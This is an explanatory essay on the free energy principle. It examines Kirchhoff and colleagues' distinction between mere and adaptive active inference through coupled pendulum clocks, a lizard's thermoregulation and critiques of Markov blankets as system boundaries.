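# Mere and Adaptive Active Inference and the Degrees of Self-Evidencing

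## What it means for a system to gather evidence for its own existence

The free energy principle is a mathematical description of things that persist. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as an account of the brain, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. According to the principle, anything that maintains a boundary with its surroundings behaves as though it were inferring the causes of what happens at that boundary, and in doing so it gathers evidence that it exists. Friston calls this behaviour, which involves both perception and action, active inference.

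Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam can be described as gathering evidence for their own existence, just as people can. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that a framework covering coupled pendulums may be too broad to explain anything about the autonomy of living things. They therefore distinguished "mere" active inference, which the pendulums show, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system selects among actions using a model of what each would lead to. Applying this distinction to a thermostat or a bacterium requires some understanding of the underlying mathematics and of why the mathematics alone does not separate the two kinds.

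The free energy principle is deliberately broad. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, assume that a thing exists and work out what it must then do, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Their answer follows from a definition of "thing" and standard results in statistical physics, which is why they call the principle almost tautological. They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. The principle yields a falsifiable claim only when a researcher commits to a specific model of a specific system.

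### The boundary

A thing has to have an inside and an outside. The free energy principle separates them with a Markov blanket, a notion from the statistics of networks: the set of states that, once known, makes a system's inside and outside statistically independent. Writing μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

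Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside, but without that knowledge they may learn a good deal, because the two sides influence each other through the blanket and so tend to vary together. If the inside and outside were independent even without knowledge of the blanket's state, they would be two unrelated systems.

The blanket consists of sensory states, which are influenced by external states but not internal ones, and active states, which are influenced by internal states but not external ones. For a single-celled organism, Friston and colleagues take the contents of the cell as the internal states, the surface of the membrane as the sensory states, and the actin filaments beneath it, which move the cell, as the active states. Influence then runs in a loop from the surroundings to the membrane, the interior, the filaments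 and back to the surroundings.

In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) stress that the blanket is a boundary in state space, the space of all configurations a system could occupy. It need not coincide with any surface in physical space, though picturing it as a skin does little harm in the case of a cell. They also give the example of a gas in which everything affects everything else over the period of interest. Such a gas has no boundary of this kind, so no part of it can be singled out as a thing against a background of other things. Researchers dispute how often real systems meet the strict condition, but a great many at least approximate it, including many that are not alive.

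### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal is the negative log probability of a state or observation under a model, −ln P(o). An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. An observation can have high surprisal without the system feeling surprised. Surprisal also depends on the kind of creature, so being under water has low surprisal for a trout and high surprisal for a cat. If a system keeps returning to its characteristic states, its long-run average surprisal equals entropy, which measures how widely those states are spread. A trout that keeps its average surprisal low stays within the narrow range of conditions in which trout are found.

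The model is a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations (o) and their hidden causes (s). It factors as P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s), where the prior, P(s), is the probability of each hidden cause before any observation, and the likelihood, P(o | s), is the probability of each observation given a cause. Calculating the surprisal of an observation requires summing P(o, s) over every cause that might have produced it. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, point out that even a simple organism has so many parts and possible configurations that it usually cannot compute this sum with the time and machinery it has.

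Variational free energy is a substitute that can be computed. Let Q(s) be the system's current belief about the hidden cause, where "belief" means only a probability distribution. Then

F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over s of Q(s) × ln(Q(s) / P(s | o)), which measures how far the belief is from the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. This divergence cannot be negative. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the negative of the divergence is never greater than the sum of P(s | o) minus the sum of Q(s), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Free energy therefore cannot fall below surprisal, and it equals surprisal only when the belief equals the posterior.

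F can be computed because P(s | o) × P(o) equals P(o, s). Substituting this turns the formula into the sum over s of Q(s) × (ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)), which requires only the belief and the generative model, not the surprisal or the true posterior. Choosing a belief with a simple form keeps the sum manageable. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound". F is distinct from the free energy of thermodynamics. Friston and colleagues explain that the entropy in F is that of a belief about external states, and that lowering F tends to raise this entropy while reducing the entropy of the internal states.

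An invented example illustrates the two terms. A lizard is either in the sun or in the shade, and its skin is either warm or cold. The lizard's generative model gives sun a prior probability of 0.8, and gives warm skin a probability of 0.9 in the sun and 0.2 in the shade. Cold skin therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 and surprisal 1.427, while warm skin has probability 0.76 and surprisal 0.274. Suppose the lizard's belief still matches its prior when its skin turns cold.

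| | Belief in sun | Skin | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | cold | 1.427 | 0.460 | 1.887 |
| After perception alone | 0.33 | cold | 1.427 | 0 | 1.427 |
| After action alone | 0.80 | warm | 0.274 | 0.132 | 0.406 |
| After action, then perception | 0.95 | warm | 0.274 | 0 | 0.274 |

Perception lowers free energy by revising the belief. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sun given cold skin is 0.08 / 0.24, or one third, and a lizard that adopts this figure removes the divergence completely. Its skin is still cold, so perception cannot bring its free energy below 1.427, the surprisal of cold skin. The lizard can lower the surprisal by crawling on to a sunlit rock, which warms its skin and so changes the observation.

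Kirchhoff and colleagues write that action can change only the surprisal. Strictly, it also changes the divergence, here from 0.460 to 0.132, because a new observation brings a new posterior. They are right that revising beliefs cannot alter the surprisal of what the lizard has already sensed. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* gives a medical example of this point. A person with a temperature of 39.8° who merely came to expect 39.8° would not survive for long, and has to act, for example by going to the doctor.

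Everything in the table could be true even if the lizard never compared possible actions. A reflex that drove it towards the light whenever its skin cooled would lower its free energy by the same amount.

### From evidence for a model to evidence for existence

In statistics, the evidence for a model is P(o), the probability the model assigns to what was observed. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of P(o), so low surprisal means high evidence. A salamander's model might be identical to the lizard's except that its prior for sun is 0.2. Warm skin has probability 0.76 under the lizard's model and 0.34 under the salamander's, so it favours the lizard's model by a little over two to one. Cold skin favours the salamander's model, by 0.66 to 0.24. By staying on warm rocks, the lizard keeps producing observations that support its own model.

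The philosopher Jakob Hohwy named this pattern "self-evidencing" in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016). He took the term from Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation, where it describes a hypothesis supported largely by the very fact it explains. Hohwy's example, adapted from Peter Lipton, is a footprint in the snow outside a window. The best explanation is a burglar, and the evidence for the burglar is the footprint itself. Hempel thought this kind of circle acceptable, and it is common in ordinary reasoning. It fails only when someone raises a rival explanation, such as hoaxers having made the print, because then independent evidence is needed. Hohwy holds that the brain is always in that position with regard to its sensory input as a whole, since it can't check that input from outside its own senses.

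In the footprint case, though, the hypothesis is separate from the person who holds it, so evidence for burglars is not evidence for the householder. Hohwy connects hypothesis and holder by quoting Friston, for whom an agent that minimises surprise is gathering as much evidence as it can that it exists, "if we regard the agent as a model of its world". The argument depends on that condition, without which self-evidencing would be a statistical fact with no bearing on survival. If the organism is the model, whatever supports the model also supports the organism. An organism that persistently met with observations its model made improbable would be drifting out of the states that define it, and would eventually cease to exist.

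In the opening chapter of his later book, *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy treats self-evidencing as an a priori matter, reached by conceptual analysis and mathematics and intended to describe any self-organising thing that exists. He adds that it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved it and others did not. The "self" refers in the first instance to the circle of model and evidence, so the term does not imply self-awareness. The 2016 paper already held that an elaborate hierarchical brain and a rudimentary system whose model barely carries information about its surroundings are self-evidencing in exactly the same sense. Any degrees of self-evidencing must therefore come from something other than the definition.

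### Being a model and having one

Kirchhoff and colleagues use a fish to explain how an organism can be a model. The fish's physiological make-up can be treated as a model of the water it lives in, because the dynamics inside the fish depend on those of its surroundings. Someone who knew enough physics could work out a good deal about the water by examining the fish's body. The fish need not contain any picture of water. Natural selection and individual development have built regularities of the environment into its body, and in this sense the whole animal is the model. *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* quotes Friston's statement that an agent "does not *have* a model of its world—it *is* a model".

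Having a model is a stronger condition. Some philosophers hold that the brain has generative models much as a traveller has a map. On this view, the models resemble the world, guide action, can be used offline, as when the traveller plans a route at home, and can be wrong. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston argue instead that an organism's internal states encode its current belief, Q, but that nothing in the brain encodes the generative model. They say the organism's adaptive behaviour "entails" the model, meaning that the model is the one under which the behaviour makes sense as inference. They apply this to the choice of actions too, so on their view even an animal that plans need not encode a generative model. The disagreement matters for sorting systems because a fish's shape suits water equally well whichever way the fish is about to turn, whereas a system that selects among actions must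 somehow respond to the difference between one turn and another.

Being a model, by contrast, requires very little. In 2022, Friston and colleagues defined the belief that goes with the most likely internal state as the true posterior given the sensory states. The divergence is then zero by definition, and free energy equals surprisal. This is legitimate mathematics, but it allows an investigator to credit a system with a belief without having found any process that forms one. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston defends such talk by comparison with the moon. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although anyone who wants to land there will need to know about the craters. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the principle's limit. A planning animal and a pendulum differ in the kind of mechanism at work, and a description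 can be exact at its own scale without identifying that mechanism.

To place a given system, we therefore need to answer four further questions. Where does its boundary lie, and does it infer anything across that boundary? Does it compare the consequences of different actions before taking one, unlike a lizard driven by reflex? If so, how far ahead does it compare them, a few seconds or a whole winter? And does its continued existence depend on what it does? A lizard that stops regulating its temperature will die and decay, but a pendulum clock can stay intact for a century after it stops.

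## The 2018 distinction between pendulums and organisms

Kirchhoff and colleagues want to explain autonomy, by which they mean an organism's capacity to regulate its interior while its surroundings keep changing. Under the free energy principle, anything with a Markov blanket looks like at least a rudimentary agent, and they are willing to call its internal states autonomous "in some sense". By that standard coupled pendulums would be autonomous too, so Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the blanket as necessary for autonomy and look for a further condition that only some systems with blankets meet.

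### Two clocks on a beam

In 1665 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam began to swing in synchrony, and did so again after he disturbed them. Each pendulum moves the beam very slightly as it swings, and the beam's movement pushes the other pendulum. Over many swings, these small pushes bring the two into a fixed rhythm. Clamping the beam would stop the clocks from affecting each other, and they would lose their synchrony.

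Kirchhoff and colleagues take the beam as the Markov blanket. Since the two clocks' pendulums interact only through the beam, anyone who knows how it is moving learns nothing more about one pendulum by watching the other. One clock's states count as internal and the other's as external, and the choice is arbitrary. On this reading, each clock is a generative model of the other, and the beam links the hidden cause (one clock's motion) to the observation (the other clock's motion).

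Kirchhoff and colleagues also need sensory and active states, so they count position as active and velocity as sensory, acknowledging that they use both terms in an extremely broad sense. They explain in an endnote that one pendulum's position can affect the other only through a force, which changes velocity directly but position only indirectly. Influence therefore runs from the first clock's position to the second clock's velocity, then to the second clock's position, and back to the first clock's velocity, much as it circulates through a cell's membrane, interior and filaments. This is ingenious, but it fits poorly with the choice of the beam as the blanket. An idealised pendulum has no states besides position and velocity, so if both belong to its blanket, it has no internal states to do the inferring.

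The claim that the clocks infer each other rests on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reveals about another. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions:

I(A; B) = D[p(a, b) ‖ p(a) × p(b)]

Suppose an observer records only whether each pendulum is to the left or right of centre. Two clocks on separate walls, with slightly different periods, drift through all four combinations, each with a probability of 0.25 over a long record. This equals the product of the separate probabilities, so the mutual information is zero. Two clocks that share a beam, and whose pendulums have settled into swinging in opposite directions, show only two combinations, each with a probability of 0.5. Their mutual information is ln(0.5 / 0.25) = ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two such variables.

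Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that the pendulums are "effectively obliged to actively infer each other", because anyone given the state of one could infer the state of the other. This conclusion goes further than the calculation, since mutual information measures only statistical dependence. Two sundials in the same garden have high mutual information, although neither affects the other. The clocks do affect each other, but in both cases an observer makes the inference. Kirchhoff and colleagues call the clocks' behaviour "mere active inference". The term implies little more than that an investigator can describe the behaviour of two systems coupled through a boundary as inference, although neither system chooses among predicted futures.

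### Choosing among predicted futures

According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, a system capable of adaptive active inference scores the available courses of action by their expected free energy, roughly the surprise and uncertainty each would bring, and takes the one with the lowest score. This requires a generative model with temporal depth, one that represents the future consequences of alternative actions. The prior probabilities come from the system's past interactions with its environment.

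The 2018 paper describes a thought experiment in which pendulums can jump from beam to beam. An ordinary clock stays where somebody hung it. A jumping pendulum capable of adaptive inference would search for beams whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum, and would settle where it could synchronise. It could do this only if its model included other pendulums hanging from other beams. The search is an action taken to gain information, like looking at someone's face to see whether they are frowning or smiling.

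Their other main example is an animal that cannot swim, standing near a riverbank. It can't observe what the water would do to it without going in, so choosing well between going in and keeping away requires a prediction. An animal with no prior beliefs about water would find the river attractive, because going in would resolve its uncertainty about what happens. It would go in and drown. After a few generations of natural selection, its relatives keep a safe distance because they expect creatures like themselves to stay on land.

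This is a weaker example of adaptive inference than it looks. A population that loses its rash members in this way may end up with animals that predict drowning and decide to stay out of the water, or equally with animals that back away from the sight or sound of moving water. Selection favours both because both avoid drowning, but only the first kind compares possible futures. A cold lizard's reflex to move towards light could have evolved in the same way.

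The authors then say that the ultimate aim of an adaptive system is to become a Huygens pendulum, a claim they concede may be counterintuitive. Such a system would live in a world so predictable that it had no uncertainty about what to do or what would happen. Their example is the sea squirt, which "eats its own brain" once it has attached itself to a suitable surface. They suggest that people never reach this condition because they live among other people, whose deep models make them hard to predict.

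The sea squirt is a problem for another of their claims, that a system unable to adapt would cease to exist. By their account, the attached adult has exchanged adaptive active inference for mere active inference, but it still pumps seawater through its body, feeds and reproduces. Either a living thing can survive without adaptive inference, or the adult still has some and so has not become like a pendulum.

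### Operational closure and sense-making

Kirchhoff and colleagues connect their account to enactivism, the view in biology and cognitive science that mind arises from the activity by which organisms maintain themselves. A central notion in enactivism is operational closure, in which the processes that make up a system sustain one another. The biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues gave the example of a cell, whose metabolism produces the boundary that separates it from its environment. If this self-production stopped, the cell's components would gradually diffuse into the surrounding molecular soup. Varela saw a paradox in the fact that a living thing must distinguish itself from its environment while staying coupled to it for energy. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose to resolve this with the Markov blanket, which makes inside and outside conditionally independent while its sensory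 and active states carry influence between them. They conclude that the blanket gives operational closure a statistical formulation.

The pendulum clocks are a counterexample to the authors' claim that any system with a Markov blanket will embody processes of self-generation. The authors say the clocks have a blanket, but the clocks did not make the beam and the beam does not maintain the clocks. Operational closure concerns which processes produce which, while a blanket concerns which variables carry information about which, so a system can have a blanket without producing any part of itself. Enactivists have objected to equating the two on much the same grounds.

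The 2018 paper gives a better account of sense-making, which it identifies with adaptive active inference. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, describes sense-making as the capacity to distinguish the "virtual" implications of paths that are otherwise equally viable. Two tracks along a riverbank may both be safe at the next step, though one leads to a crumbling edge. An animal that chooses the other track for that reason is responding to a fall that could happen but has not.

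### Are pendulums enslaved to the present?

To explain why the clocks cannot be adaptive, Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that their motion forms a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends on the present one and on nothing earlier:

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

Such a system, they say, is "enslaved" by its here and now and cannot change its relation to the world. Organisms have dependencies over many timescales, so they can free themselves from their immediate conditions.

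However, whether a system forms a Markov chain depends on which of its variables the description includes. A pendulum described only by its position does not form one, because the bob may be moving left or right at the bottom of its swing, and an observer needs an earlier position to tell which. If the description also includes velocity, earlier positions add no information about where the pendulum will go next.

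The same is true of a squirrel that buries nuts in October and returns to them in January. An observer who knew only its location and hunger would need to know about October to explain the visit. But the burial affects January only through traces in the squirrel's brain and in the ground, so a description of the present that includes those traces makes information about October unnecessary. The authors define a state broadly enough to include every detail of neuronal activity that might describe a brain, so by their own standard the squirrel and its surroundings form a Markov chain too.

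A system that depends only on its present state can still look ahead. A chess player can work out several moves from the position on the board without knowing how the game reached it. Researchers commonly assume the Markov property when they model planning. In a Markov decision process, a standard framework for this work, the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

The authors also say that a Markov chain contains no reciprocal influences and that its conditional independencies run in one direction. But reciprocal influence synchronises the clocks. The loop between them disappears only when we list the successive states of the pair as a whole in time order, and we can do the same for an organism and its environment. Conditional independence also has no direction, because if the future is independent of the past given the present, then the past is independent of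 the future given the present. Causes do precede their effects, but this is true of organisms as well as clocks.

The argument would be sounder if it were about what the present state contains. In January, the squirrel's brain contains information about where the nuts are and perhaps about what digging there would bring, while the clock has only its current position and motion and the forces acting on it.

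### Regulation without prediction

Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue from homeostasis. Organisms monitor variables such as body temperature and react when something pushes these variables out of range. The authors infer from this that an organism must have a generative model with temporal depth, and so must be able to choose among options.

The inference fails because a regulator can correct errors without predicting anything. Let x be the regulated variable and x* its proper value. A correction of −k × (x − x*), where k is a number between 0 and 1, opposes every deviation. With k at 0.5, a temperature two degrees too high falls to one degree too high, then half a degree, and so on. The correction depends only on the present error, not on any later time or alternative action.

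Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe homeostatic reflexes as feedback loops in which a deviation produces an error signal that triggers an opposing response. They also sketch a creature loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*. It expects to find nutrient at its receptors, so a shortage counts as prediction error. At each step it compares the new error with the previous one. If the error has shrunk, it keeps swimming in the same direction. If the error has grown, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Over time this takes it up a nutrient gradient.

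The creature is too simple to represent how its states develop over several samples, so a trivial dip in concentration may send it tumbling out of a rich stream. Corcoran and colleagues call swimming and tumbling "policies", but the creature never predicts what either would lead to. In their account, only agents that evaluate expected free energy have temporal depth, because only that evaluation requires a model of each action's consequences.

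A system can prepare for an event without choosing to. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* contrasts systems that correct themselves in response to events with systems that begin to adjust beforehand, a capacity known as allostasis. A horse that grows its winter coat as the days shorten is ready for cold it has not yet felt, but Corcoran and colleagues point out that the coat is a physiological response to daylight, not a strategic decision. Seth, in *simulating interoceptive inference*, announced a study led by Alec Tschantz and Giovanni Pezzulo that simulated homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control as separate forms of active inference. The argument from homeostasis to temporal depth does not address these differences.

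Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity also falls between correcting errors and comparing futures. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) quotes his definition, in which an adaptive system near the boundary of its viability distinguishes tendencies that approach the boundary from tendencies that recede from it, and turns the former into the latter. An organism might do this by sensing the direction and speed of its own drift. This is more than correcting an error, because the organism responds before it reaches the limit, but it does not require predicting what another action would have brought about.

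A defender of the 2018 distinction might reply that a well-adapted reflex behaves as though the organism had compared the outcomes and picked the best. That is true, but this defence undermines the distinction's purpose, which was to separate organisms from pendulums. If temporal depth is only a way of describing behaviour, an ingenious enough investigator could attribute it to the clocks too. If it is a feature of the mechanism, a steady body temperature does not show that an organism has it.

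### What survives

In the 2018 paper, Kirchhoff and colleagues also give a formulation that depends on neither argument. They attribute a kind of autonomy to systems whose active states depend on internal states encoding beliefs about the consequences of action. Such a system must have internal states that vary with the predicted consequences of each action, and its actions must depend on those states.

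If an animal avoids a river because it predicts that it would drown, discovering that the water is only ankle-deep changes its prediction, and it may wade across. An animal that simply backs away from the sound of water will keep doing so, whatever it learns about the depth. A clock doesn't act on predictions either. Forces and the pendulum's current motion determine where it swings next, and no part of the clock represents where a different swing would have led.

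*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) later formalized agents that satisfy a demanding version of this condition. These agents have beliefs about what their actions would bring about and about what they would then believe. Such an animal might put one foot in a river because it predicts that it would then know the depth and could use that knowledge to decide about the rest of the crossing. The calculation is recursive because the score of the first action depends on the choices the agent would make after learning its result.

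Without the two failed arguments, the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference no longer matches the one between non-living and living things. The remaining condition is that a system's actions depend on predictions of their consequences. This condition does not mention metabolism or self-maintenance, so an organism that regulated itself entirely by reflex would be classed with the clocks. That is awkward for a paper about the autonomy of life, but it makes the distinction easier to apply, because an investigator can apply the condition to anything that acts without first deciding whether it is alive.

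### How the authors restated it

Kirchhoff (2018), in *Hierarchical Markov blankets and adaptive active inference*, used the distinction against Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, who had characterised living systems as Markov blankets nested within Markov blankets. They had also suggested that nodes of the World Wide Web could have blankets, and Kirchhoff thought that so broad an account of life risked being vacuous. He put the contrast more sharply than before, writing that a system limited to mere active inference "cannot sample over counterfactual outcomes of its own actions". He reasoned that this ability is arguably essential to life, so not everything with a blanket is alive. Few people would dispute that conclusion, but Kirchhoff reached it by assuming that every living thing can sample in this way, and he repeated the Markov-chain argument to show that pendulums cannot.

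Kiverstein and colleagues returned to the distinction in 2022 while considering how engineers might build artificial agents with needs and goals of their own. They define adaptive active inference as actively selecting actions that minimise expected free energy, which favours both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information. They describe the pendulums more cautiously than the 2018 paper does. They write that an investigator can describe coupled pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states, but "this is only a description". They add that a statistical correlation between two systems is not enough to make either system's states meaningful to that system. High mutual information between the clocks may therefore justify describing them in terms of inference, but it does not show that their states mean anything to them.

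Kiverstein and colleagues appeal to time in a new form. They hold that the past is irrelevant to describing how pendulums synchronise, whereas adaptive systems depend on the path they have taken. Many organisms do depend on their past, but so does a piece of magnetised iron, whose present state reflects its history even though it does not select anything.

They are more ambitious about the adaptive kind. They reject the view that the free energy principle is only a tool for predicting behaviour, and they want models of adaptive active inference to represent, in idealised form, a real property of agents. The distinction therefore also separates as-if descriptions from claims about how a system is organised. The mathematics cannot determine which applies, because a modeller can write down an expected free energy for a system that never computes one.

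Their own example is a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and colleagues, that chooses between running and tumbling by comparing the expected value of each. The programmers wrote this comparison into the simulation, so it does take place. The creature that Corcoran and colleagues describe climbs the same sort of gradient by checking whether its error has grown since the last sample. An observer who saw only the two creatures' paths might be unable to tell which one had predicted anything.

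## First step: fixing the system's boundary and asking whether it infers anything

Before classifying a system's active inference as mere or adaptive, we have to decide which variables lie inside the system, which form its boundary and which lie outside. This choice can determine whether the system infers anything.

An invented example is a program that monitors a factory machine. A sound machine makes good parts two-thirds of the time, and a worn one makes them one-third of the time. Once a day the program starts up, examines one part and opens a file containing a single number. It adds 1 if the part is good and subtracts 1 if it is faulty, then saves the file and shuts down. If the number reaches −5, the program stops the machine.

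By Bayes' rule, a good part doubles the odds that the machine is sound, because (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, and a faulty part halves them. If the odds are even when the number is 0, a number n corresponds to odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the machine is sound. At −5, the odds are 32 to 1 that it is worn.

If we count the file as part of the system, the system has an internal state that tracks a hidden cause and changes exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If we instead count the file as part of the surroundings, the same program starts every morning in an identical state, receives a number and a part, and returns a number that is one higher or one lower. It does arithmetic, and nothing that persists inside it carries any information about the machine.

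Either boundary may be right, depending on the question. A programmer looking for a bug would draw it around the code, while a manager who wants to know whether worn machines will go unnoticed would include the file. We therefore can't fully answer whether a system infers without saying where the system ends.

### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a Markov blanket cannot itself tell us where to draw a system's boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notion in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Statisticians use it to find which variables they can leave out of a calculation, without assuming that it marks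 a physical border. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets". They reserve "Friston blankets" for the real borders between agents and their surroundings that appear in writing on the free energy principle, and they say that writers on the principle often slip from one meaning to the other.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's cortex can make neurons in the spine fire, which makes the leg move. If the cortical command is the internal state, its blanket includes its effect, the firing of the spinal neurons, and another cause of that effect, the hammer. The hammer is included because, if we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck gives us less reason to suspect a cortical command. This makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't help,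 because a bystander who kicks the leg then becomes part of the boundary for the same reason.

In each case the investigator picks an internal state and the blanket follows from it, so the blanket cannot justify the choice. Bruineberg and colleagues find the same problem in Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", which others often cite as showing a boundary that forms by itself. Simulated particles moved through a fluid under Newtonian and electrochemical forces until they formed a clump. Friston took the eight most densely connected elements as internal states and traced their blanket, which surrounded them rather like a cell membrane. But he used only the electrochemical influences to determine which elements were connected, and did not explain why he left out the Newtonian forces. Because the particles interacted only at short range, the blanket was also likely to lie close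 around the elements he had chosen.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders of the principle face a dilemma. They can treat blankets as a modelling tool, which is harmless but doesn't settle where minds or organisms end. Or they can treat blankets as real borders, but then they need further premises about what exists, and their philosophical conclusions rest on those premises.

The philosopher Andy Clark takes a position between these. He writes that finding a blanket indicates some kind of boundary responsible for the statistical pattern, and that such boundaries are often movable and multiple. Bruineberg and colleagues find this relatively unobjectionable, although it presupposes a close fit between the model and what it models. Clark's view suits the factory program well, since the code alone has one boundary and the code with its file has another.

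Some commentators on the article accepted its distinction and proposed moving the blanket into the agent's own model, so that the boundary that matters for cognition is the one the agent draws when it represents its interactions with the world. An animal has to distinguish what its own actions cause from what would have happened anyway. Rats, for example, respond differently to a light they turned on themselves than to the same light when it comes on as a signal for food. The proposal may be right about rats, but it cannot be the first step in sorting systems, because it assumes that the system already has a model in which to draw the boundary.

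Defenders of the principle can answer more directly that the boundary depends on which parts of a system physically influence which others, and that investigators discover these influences rather than choose them. This answer works only if the pattern of influences produces the statistical independence that defines a blanket.

### From influences to independence

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a system with a blanket. It has one external variable η, one boundary variable b and one internal variable μ, all normally distributed. The table shows their precision matrix, the inverse of their covariance matrix.

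| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The zeros mean that η and μ are independent given b. Inverting the matrix shows that they are correlated when b is not given, with a coefficient of one-third. It also shows that when the boundary has the value b, the expected external and internal states are both −b/2, so the expected internal state determines the expected external one. Da Costa and colleagues call this correspondence a synchronisation map and use it to justify saying that internal states encode information about external states.

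A map from expected internal states to expected external states exists if any two boundary states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. This condition is easy to meet. With one internal, one boundary and one external variable, it holds whenever the internal variable depends on the boundary variable at all. With more variables, Da Costa and colleagues show that randomly chosen couplings satisfy it with probability 1 if there are at least as many internal variables as boundary variables. The condition therefore cannot by itself distinguish inference from correlation.

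Da Costa and colleagues assume the blanket, whereas earlier papers had tried to derive it. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that those papers treated two different definitions as equivalent. One requires that internal and external states do not act on each other directly, and the other that they are statistically independent given the boundary. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, the inside and outside of a four-variable system interact only through the boundary, yet their figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 between inside and outside given both boundary states. The correlation arises because the boundary's past states affected both sides, and its present state need not reveal what those past states were.

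The original argument also used a "free energy lemma" to get from physical motion to inference. According to the lemma, there is always a belief, fixed by the internal states alone, such that the system moves as though it were reducing free energy. Biehl and colleagues constructed some systems for which no such belief exists, and others for which one exists but lies arbitrarily far from the true posterior. Friston had argued that the divergence between the belief and the posterior must be zero because it does not vary with the system's internal and active states, but a constant divergence can be nonzero.

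Later versions of the theory tie the belief to the most likely internal state instead. This avoids the counterexamples, but that state depends only on the boundary. As Biehl and colleagues point out, it then becomes unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of the system rather than to the boundary itself. Their objections concern the claim that agents that minimise free energy emerge wherever there is a boundary. They add that the objections do not affect models in which a researcher assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, as when a simulated agent is programmed to do so.

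Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but none refuted the principle. They conceded that early formulations had not said that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which no state responds to all the others. This condition excludes the counterexamples. Adding it is a fair way to repair a theorem, but it leaves open how many real systems meet the condition.

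### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, answered this for the simplest relevant systems, whose variables influence each other weakly and linearly under random noise. Write c(x, y) for the strength with which y acts on x, and let s and a be the sensory and active states. To a good approximation, the boundary makes inside and outside independent only if

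c(η, s) × c(μ, s) + c(η, a) × c(μ, a) = 0

Each product is large when one boundary state acts strongly on both the inside and the outside, which is the leak that Biehl and colleagues had found. The sum can be zero by coincidence. It is also zero if influence runs only one way round a loop, from the outside to the senses, then to the inside, the actions and back to the outside, because no boundary state then acts on both sides. Even these loops generally lose their Markov blankets when the couplings become stronger.

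Physicists divide the motion of a noisy system at steady state into a part that moves towards more probable states and a "solenoidal" part that circulates among equally probable ones. To connect motion with free energy, the derivation must also assume that there is no circulation between actions and the outside, which is harder to satisfy. For weakly coupled linear systems, Aguilera and colleagues show that this circulation is proportional to c(η, a) − c(a, η), the effect of actions on the outside minus the effect of the outside on actions. By definition, the outside has no direct effect on actions, so c(a, η) is zero, and the circulation disappears only if actions have no direct effect on the outside either.

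The same reasoning removes the direct influence of the senses on the inside. This leaves a chain from the outside to the senses, then the actions, then the inside, with equal influence in both directions along every link. But living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings to control the flow of matter and energy. The 2020 reply by Friston and colleagues allows some circulation, such as between the inside and actions in animals whose nerve cells generate the rhythm of breathing. It still excludes circulation between actions and the outside, so the difficulty remains.

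Aguilera and colleagues also object to the way the theory uses averages. It averages the motion over all the histories that could have led to the present boundary state, and treats the result as if it described how the system's most likely state changes. In one of their two-variable models, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the averaged motion points away from it. In their weakly coupled systems, the two quantities agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. Averaging discards history, so it can miss that two animals with the same boundary state may be about to act differently because of their different pasts.

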